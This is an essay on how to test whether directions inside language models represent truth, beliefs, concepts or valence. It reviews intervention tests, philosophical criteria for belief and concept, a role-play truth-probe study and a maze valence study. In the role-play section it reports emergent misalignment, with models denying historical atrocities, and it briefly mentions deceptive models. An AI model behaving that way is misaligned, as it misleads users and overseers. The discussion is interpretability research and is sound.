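A defender of the interventions can ask how we know that two directions are unconnected in the network's ordinary computation. Sutter and colleagues admit that "unconnected" is hard to define, but propose two conditions, either of which should generally be enough. The first is that the directions concern unrelated things, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The second is that moving along one direction doesn't change how the other affects the output. The first condition won't help much with truth, because most rival concepts, such as association and popularity, are closely related to truth.

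### The order of the tests

Training the alignment map for addition took 95 minutes for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, whereas checking whether a latent is active takes almost no time. It makes sense to begin with cheap tests that can rule a candidate out:

1. **Run the network without interventions.** If it doesn't give the answers that the proposed algorithm gives, the algorithm is wrong or needs restricting. This is enough to reject the claim that gender controls the verb.
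2. **Check when the candidate is active.** It should respond to the concept with the right sign, and not respond when the concept is absent. This catches latents that match a direction but are inert.
3. **Steer in both directions, at moderate strength.** If the relevant answers don't change, later layers probably don't read the candidate. If they do change, the researcher has shown control and nothing more.
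4. **Remove the candidate.** Compare the effect with that of removing random directions. A much larger effect supports use, while a similar one counts against it unless the network has a backup.
5. **Run interchange interventions with the simplest map that works.** Start with neurons, then try rotations, and only then more flexible maps. Test the result on new names and wordings.
6. **Repeat the search for false hypotheses and for a network with random weights.** If these do about as well, the result of the previous step is weak evidence.
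7. **Swap the parts separately, then together.** If a swap works along one diagonal but not for the whole plane, the feature is probably a parasite.
8. **Use pairs for which the concept and its rivals predict different outputs.** Take "Paris is not in Spain" as the base and "Rome is in Italy" as the source, and ask the model whether the base is true. Both sentences are true, so swapping a truth feature should leave the answer at TRUE. The city and country belong together only in the source, so swapping a feature for belonging should change the answer to FALSE.

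## Testing the criteria against how people use the word

Even if a direction passes every intervention test, the tests establish only what it does in the network, not whether the model believes anything. To claim that it does, we also need an attribution criterion, a stated condition under which a network counts as having a belief, a concept or some other state. We have reason to adopt a criterion only if it roughly matches how competent speakers use the word, or if we can justify the differences.

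### Cases and verdicts

To test a criterion, we collect cases where speakers clearly apply the word, clearly withhold it, or argue about whether it applies. Then we compare their verdicts with what the criterion implies. For example, one crude criterion is that someone believes p if they assert p.

| Case | Usual verdict | What the criterion implies |
|---|---|---|
| A woman says the shop is open and walks there to buy milk | She believes it | She believes it |
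| An actor playing Aristotle says that the Sun goes round the Earth | He doesn't believe it | He believes it |
| A cat waits by its bowl at the usual time | It believes dinner is due | It believes nothing |
| A language model trained to answer as Aristotle says that the Sun goes round the Earth | Disputed | It believes it |

If a criterion gets the clear cases right, we have some reason to trust it on the disputed ones. This criterion is wrong about the actor and the cat, so we shouldn't trust it about the language model.

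When a criterion conflicts with usage, we can revise the criterion, as we should here. We can also revise the usage, as people did when they stopped calling whales fish, or drop the attribution, as chemists did with phlogiston, a substance they had thought burning things released.

Stephen Stich, in *A Content Theory of Belief*, takes seriously the possibility that we should drop "belief" even for people. He thinks the concepts of everyday psychology could turn out to be true of nothing, like many in folk medicine. So he first describes how people use "believes", without assuming that the word names anything, and then asks whether science has a use for it. On his account, if I say that Ann believes the shop is open, I mean roughly that she is in a state with the same content as the state that would play the central part in causing me to say "the shop is open" in the ordinary, sincere way.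 This excludes an actor reciting the line, because the actor's words have a different kind of cause. The account is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody knows what counts as ordinary, sincere assertion for a system that learned to continue any speaker's text.

Curry (2018), in *How Beliefs Are Like Colors*, distinguishes the beliefs that people attribute to one another, and to cats, from the cognitive states that some scientists posit and also call beliefs. In his view, to believe something is to be disposed to act, react, think and feel in a pattern that an attributor identifies with taking the world to be some way. If he is right, no direction in a network could be a belief of this kind, though a direction might help to produce the pattern. A researcher who finds a "belief direction" would have found at most the scientists' kind, and couldn't assume that what people ordinarily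 say about believers is true of the network.

### When to revise the word

Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept with a more exact one "explication". In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he set four conditions for the new concept:

- Similarity: we can use it in most of the cases where people used the old one, though the two may differ considerably.
- Exactness: it has precise rules of use.
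- Fruitfulness: it helps us to state many general truths.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other conditions allow.

His example was fish. Zoologists' concept of a fish excludes whales, which the older usage covered, but the animals it includes have much more in common than living in water, so zoologists can say more about all of them.

Suppose we define "the model believes p" as "p scores above a cut-off on a truth probe". This definition is exact and simple, and it would be fruitful if the score predicted which claims the model defends, reasons from and acts on. Its similarity to the ordinary meaning of "believes" is more doubtful, because the probe may respond to whether a claim is popular or plausible.

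Peter Strawson objected that explication can change the subject. For example, someone who asks whether a model believes its own medical advice may get an exact answer to a different question. I think the objection matters most when people redefine a word but keep drawing conclusions that depend on its ordinary meaning, such as that a model which "believes" p must be sincere when it asserts p.

Ku uses the example of consciousness to argue for revising a concept rather than abandoning it. Eliminativists hold that consciousness does not exist, while reductionists hold that it is a physical phenomenon that differs from what people first thought. Ku argues that reductionism is more charitable to speakers because it interprets them as often speaking the truth, with some claims in need of revision. We would need a compelling reason to interpret them instead as talking falsely nearly all the time.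 Reductionism also posits nothing extra, since it only allows new names for combinations of things we already accept. An eliminativist also has trouble explaining why suffering is bad if nobody consciously suffers.

The argument from charity works only if something real makes most of the claims true. Nothing real makes most claims about phlogiston true, so charity can't justify keeping that concept. The argument also supports keeping a concept more strongly than applying it to new cases. It gives us a strong reason to keep the word "belief" but only a weak one to apply it to Llama, because nearly everything people say about one another's beliefs would stay true if we stopped saying that language models have beliefs.

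### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose a criterion designed for language models. The usual ways of finding out what someone believes don't work well here. We can offer a person a dollar if P is true or a dollar if Q is true, and learn from the choice which one she thinks more likely. A model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. But we can inspect its activations, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth that meets four conditions:

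- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it gives consistent results for logical combinations of sentences and for rewordings. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same result as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

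A representation can meet each condition more or less fully, and the more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. They also connect it with the principle of charity in Davidson and Lewis, who thought we can't interpret someone without crediting her with many sensible beliefs. Lewis's version allows for errors that we would have made with the same evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein considered a similar requirement, that beliefs be reasonable, but rejected it because reasonableness is harder to test and does less to explain success.

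We can test the accuracy condition only on settled questions. That rules out "Humans have free will" and forecasts about the economy, though we might especially like to know whether a model represents such claims as true. Coherence is easier to test. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should give "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to 1. However, coherence alone is too weak a condition, as the failures of contrast-consistent search showed.

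Uniformity departs furthest from ordinary usage. We would still say a woman has beliefs if her brain stored facts about cities in one way and facts about numbers in another. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the condition as pragmatic. If a representation of truth had a different form in every subject, we couldn't use it to find out what a model believes about a new subject. In Carnap's terms, they give up some similarity for fruitfulness. They cite Marks and Tegmark's finding of different truth directions for closely related kinds of statement as weak evidence that current models fail the condition.

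To test whether a model uses a representation, they imagine one advising someone who is about to go out in the rain and could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. They then imagine moving the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it relied on the representation. Other cases are harder because true beliefs help both honest and deceptive models, so we would need to know which kind we had before predicting the output.

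Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over a conversation. They also accept that language models may have nothing that meets the four conditions. In that case, they would see little point in attributing beliefs to the models.

### Fodor's conditions as tests

Concepts need their own criterion. Fodor (1998) argued that concepts must act as mental causes and effects, apply to things in the world, combine into thoughts and larger concepts, and be shareable between people, and that many of them must be learned. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) turns most of these conditions into four tests for image networks.

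They drew 18 classes of picture and gave them invented names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. A "dax", for example, was made of ovals in a horizontal layout with clean edges. They tested five networks:

- **Grounding.** When only the layout, shape or edge of a picture changes, the label should change with it. The networks were right about 98% of the time.
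- **Types.** A detector for "vertical" that was trained on some classes should work on others. Even when each property appeared in only one training class, detectors were about 75% accurate on new classes, where guessing would give 33% or 50%.
- **Modularity.** Removing layout from the activations should leave shape and edge readable. It largely did.
- **Causation.** After layout is removed, the network should only be able to guess at layout when it names a picture. All five networks failed, and still got the layout right far more often than chance.

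The failure has several possible explanations. Lovering and Pavlick removed one direction from the final activations, but the network could have held the same information elsewhere or in a non-linear form. It could also have stored "horizontal oval" as a separate item and used that. They stress that their tests evaluate the network and the removal tool together. The result is several years old and is weak evidence about current models, but the tests are still a useful guide to what a claim about a concept involves.

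Lovering and Pavlick also asked 150 people to name the pictures. The majority's label matched the official one only 63% of the time, often because people couldn't see whether an edge was fuzzy. If we required a network to agree with people's labels, we would penalize it for detecting details that people missed. Lovering and Pavlick point out that someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk can still have the concept of a cat. We should therefore test the criteria against what people would call a thing if they saw it properly.

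### A truth probe applied to role-play

Under a simple criterion, a model believes p if p's score on a truth probe is closer to the average score for true statements than to the average for false ones. We can test this criterion on models that play characters.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* provides suitable data. Its experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, with ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, there were 120 statements that the character would have believed, for example that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. All of the statements are false, so a difference between the two groups can't be due to some statements being true and others false.

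The experimenters induced the characters with prompts, with examples in the prompt, and by fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character. They also used Open Character Training, a longer procedure that trains a model first on a description of a character's voice and worldview, then on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad material, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly well beyond that topic.

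They trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and set the scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They also had each model assert a false claim, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded how often it stood by the claim. In a further test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama were:

| Training | Rise in truth score | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
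|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on average, while true statements that the characters would have accepted scored 0.86. By our criterion, then, a model fine-tuned to play Darwin typically doesn't believe in the aether. We would say the same of an actor playing him, and the model's behaviour fits that comparison. It answered questions about its identity in character 98% of the time, but when challenged it gave up most of the false claims, often while staying in character, and stood by 65% of the true ones.

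Open Character Training is a disputed case. The model defends its character's errors much as a believer would, but the truth scores of those errors rose only modestly. Relative to falsehoods the character would have rejected, they rose by 0.124 at layer 30 and 0.201 at layer 56.

The figures for emergent misalignment aren't strictly comparable with the others. The rise of 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse people who committed them, while the behavioural tests covered 390 statements of thirteen kinds. We also can't apply our criterion from the rise alone, because it doesn't show whether the final score was above the midpoint.

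It is unclear whether these probes track coherence or likelihood. This matters here because, as the paper notes, errors from the past are falsehoods that sound plausible. If fine-tuning raised the scores of the characters' errors by 0.05, to 0.43, those errors must have scored about 0.38 before the model was playing a character, well above the average false statement. A probe that responded partly to plausibility would produce this pattern, so the paper's numbers strengthen this doubt.

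The format is another confound, because the original probe was trained on plain text but scored statements inside a chat. In Llama it still ranked true statements above false ones at layer 56, with an AUC of 0.92, but it was no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Training can also rotate the truth direction. The cosine between the old and new directions was about 0.58 for emergent misalignment and 0.40 for Open Character Training, so the experimenters fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model. For emergent misalignment, the original probe gave an equal or larger rise than the new probes did. But for Open Character Training, only the new probes showed that scores fell for modern truths the model's character would have rejected.

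Probe scores were only loosely connected to behaviour for individual statements. The fine-tuned characters defended about 7% of statements that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above. This is some evidence that the probe tracks a state related to belief, but the connection is too weak for the score to settle disputed cases by itself. The paper recommends using probes and behaviour together.

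### Labels for feelings

Researchers also label representations with words for feelings. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes representations of emotion concepts and what they do in the model. Other recent papers describe a "pain axis" and a "functional welfare axis". Such labels could affect how people monitor a model and whether they think its welfare matters. But a direction called "fear" might track descriptions of dangerous situations rather than fear. Hiranya Peiris raised this possibility in 2026 for apparently emotional representations in general.

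*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) treats this as a problem of construct validity, an idea psychologists developed in the 1950s for psychological tests. A measure has construct validity if the evidence supports interpreting it as a measure of the named thing rather than of something else. For instance, scores on an anxiety questionnaire should agree with other measures of anxiety, should not depend on reading ability, and should be higher before an exam.

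The construct here is valence, meaning how good or bad an outcome is. Li and colleagues test the claim that a certain direction gives the valence of what has just happened to the model in a game. If the claim is right, the reading along that direction should be the same for two games that end in the same known outcome, however the model learned of the outcome.

### The wind in the maze

The model makes fifteen moves in an 11-by-11 text maze. One kind of tile adds 15 points to its score and another subtracts 15. At a fixed point, a wind carries the model to one of these tiles, whatever it does. In half the games, a message names the tile three steps in advance. Each of these games is paired with one that has the same maze and wind but no message, so the message gives the model information without affecting where the wind carries it.

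After the wind, the game may also give a receipt, which is either numeric ("+15" or "−15") or a sentence stating that the wind added or subtracted fifteen points. In separate checks, every model could identify from either kind of receipt whether its score had gone up or down.

Li and colleagues computed the direction as the difference between average activations after good and bad outcomes, using 100 mazes, and tested it on 200 others. Their measure was again AUC, here for good outcomes scoring above bad ones. To see how well a direction transfers from one condition to another, they calculated

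retained signal = (AUC in the new condition − 0.5) / (AUC in the original condition − 0.5).

In Qwen3-4B, for example, a direction fitted on numeric receipts had an AUC of 0.670 on numeric receipts and 0.648 on verbal ones. It kept 87% of its signal above chance (0.148 / 0.170).

| Model | Retained from numbers to words | Retained from announced to unannounced games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.87 | 0.24 |
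| Qwen3-8B | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.61 | 0.34 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-4B after training in mazes | 0.97 | 0.40 |

The middle column shows that the direction isn't tied to the characters "+15". (Gemma's figure is above 1 because its signal on numeric receipts was already close to chance.) Transfer from words to numbers was weaker, ranging from 0.37 to 0.88.

In the last column, both games ended with the same numeric receipt, yet much of the signal disappeared. Li and colleagues conclude that the reading depends on the history. But some of the loss occurs because outcomes are harder to read in unannounced games with any direction. In Qwen3-4B, a direction fitted on announced games had an AUC of 0.580 on unannounced ones, but even a direction fitted on unannounced games reached only 0.670. Relative to the chance level of 0.5, the transferred direction therefore retained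 0.080 / 0.170, or 47%, of the available signal. The same calculation gives about half for Qwen3-8B and GPT-oss-20B, and all of it for Gemma. So the dependence on history is probably real in three of the four original models, but smaller than it appears in the table.

Li and colleagues also edited the transcripts of announced games. When they swapped the announcement for that of the opposite outcome and changed nothing else, the average gap between good and bad outcomes vanished. In one pair of games it went from 16.5 to −5.1. Swapping the report of where the wind had carried the model removed only 18% of the gap on average. But these games had no receipts, and the landing report gave only coordinates, so the announcement was the only sentence that stated the outcome. This makes the result weaker evidence for the influence of history than it seems. A better test of that influence would swap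 the announcement and keep an explicit receipt.

If a model anticipates a reward, a measure of valence should also separate good from bad as soon as the reward is announced, and the gap should grow as the reward approaches. The gap grew in three of the four original models but shrank in Gemma.

### Steering against removal

The announcement strongly affected how Qwen3-4B played, although no move could prevent the wind. A bad announcement changed about 41% of the moves before the wind, and a good one changed about 24%.

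The direction can steer the model. To imitate a bad announcement, Li and colleagues added the average shift that one causes along the direction in games without an announcement. This changed 3.8% of moves, while shifts of the same size in random directions changed at most 1%. A shift six times as large changed about half of the moves.

Then they removed the direction in announced games. If the model used it to respond to announcements, removing it should have made play after good and bad announcements more similar. The moves in the two kinds of game differed 31.3% of the time before removal and 30.3% afterwards. The model evidently doesn't need the direction at that layer to respond to the announcement, but it could still recover the information from earlier words or use the direction at other layers.

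A researcher who had run only the steering experiment could have correctly reported that a valence direction controls behaviour. But the report would have wrongly implied that the direction explains how the model normally responds to good and bad news.

### After reinforcement learning

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) reported that reinforcement learning in mazes, which trains a model by rewarding good play, recruits a "functional welfare axis". Li and colleagues repeated that training on Qwen3-4B and reran all their tests.

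| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direction's share of successful predictions of future reward | 3% | 38% |
| Effect of announcements lost when the direction is removed at three layers | 2% | 19% |
| Signal retained from announced to unannounced games | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The "share" in the top row comes from using the direction, together with facts such as the model's position, to predict how much reward remained in the game. After training, these predictors accounted for about 26% of the variation in remaining reward, and the direction contributed 38% of that, or about 10% of the total variation. Li and colleagues had set a minimum share of 10% in advance, so the direction failed this test before training and passed it afterwards.

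The trained model also relied more on the direction. Steering at natural strength now changed only 1% of its moves, but this was because its play had become more predictable. Most of the dependence on history remained, according to the published measure. If we again compare the transferred direction with one fitted on unannounced games, the retained signal rises from 47% to 80%.

These changes come from a single training run. Another run, with smaller batches and a longer schedule, gave a share of only 9%. We don't know how often such training would produce the stronger result.

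Li and colleagues conclude that the direction is related to value but doesn't measure outcome valence independently of history. Whether it should be called "valence" depends partly on what we mean by the word. Suppose two employees get the same bonus today, but one has known about it for a month. We wouldn't expect them to feel the same, and we wouldn't conclude that one has no feelings about the money. On theories in which expectation is part of an emotion, we should expect the reading to depend on history. Someone who favours such a theory should specify which histories ought to raise the reading and which ought to lower it, because otherwise no result could count against the label.

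Monitoring a model's welfare remains difficult in practice under either theory, because the same outcome could give different readings in two conversations if the model received the information at different times.

### Concepts, proxies and purposes

Some philosophers think that features already justify using words such as "concept" fairly generously. Beckmann and Queloz argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that a model has a basic kind of conceptual understanding when a feature connects the many ways something can appear. Their example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses were only to that bridge.

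These are good reasons to prefer the label "Golden Gate Bridge" to "bridge" or "famous landmark". Amplifying the feature adds less support, since the maze direction could steer a model that barely depended on it. Beckmann and Queloz want researchers to develop conceptions of understanding that fit these systems instead of asking for a yes or no, which amounts to revising how people use the word. They don't claim that models understand as people do.

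Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, would rather introduce a new term. He starts from modest criteria that some animals meet, to avoid defining concepts so richly that networks fail automatically. An animal with concepts can recombine them and apply them to things that aren't in front of it. A dog might treat another dog as a hunting partner one day and as a threat the next, while always treating a third dog as a threat. Boge also draws on an account in which having the concept of a colour requires having a concept of a contrasting colour, and concepts of other properties, such as shapes, to combine them with. A single latent can't meet this condition, however well its label fits.

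Boge holds that networks have functional concept proxies, internal structures that often give a network the abilities concepts give people but sometimes fail in ways that reveal the difference. He hesitates to call them concepts because of the kinds of mistakes networks make and because there is little evidence that networks are conscious, which he thinks sometimes matters to how concepts work. The new term lets us credit a network with an ability without implying everything that "concept" implies. But people make odd mistakes too, so we need to know which failures show that something is only a proxy.

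He also describes a case in which a network succeeds because it has picked up a real pattern that people have no concept for. No test against usage can handle this case, since there is no word whose usage we could compare with the feature, and any familiar label would be wrong.

Labels matter less on Frances Egan's view. In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), she argues that the core of a computational theory is a description of the mathematical function a system computes. Theorists add everyday content, such as "edge" for a state in the visual system, as a gloss to explain how computing that function helps the system in its normal surroundings. The same computation might call for a different gloss in other surroundings, so attributing content serves the explainer's purposes.

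In the maze example, then, the full description of the direction is what raises it, what lowers it and what it affects. "Valence" is a short label for that description, and the measurements limit which labels fit. After reinforcement learning, "valence" may help someone explain the model's moves, but it would mislead someone comparing how a model is doing across conversations, because the reading also depends on what the model was told beforehand.
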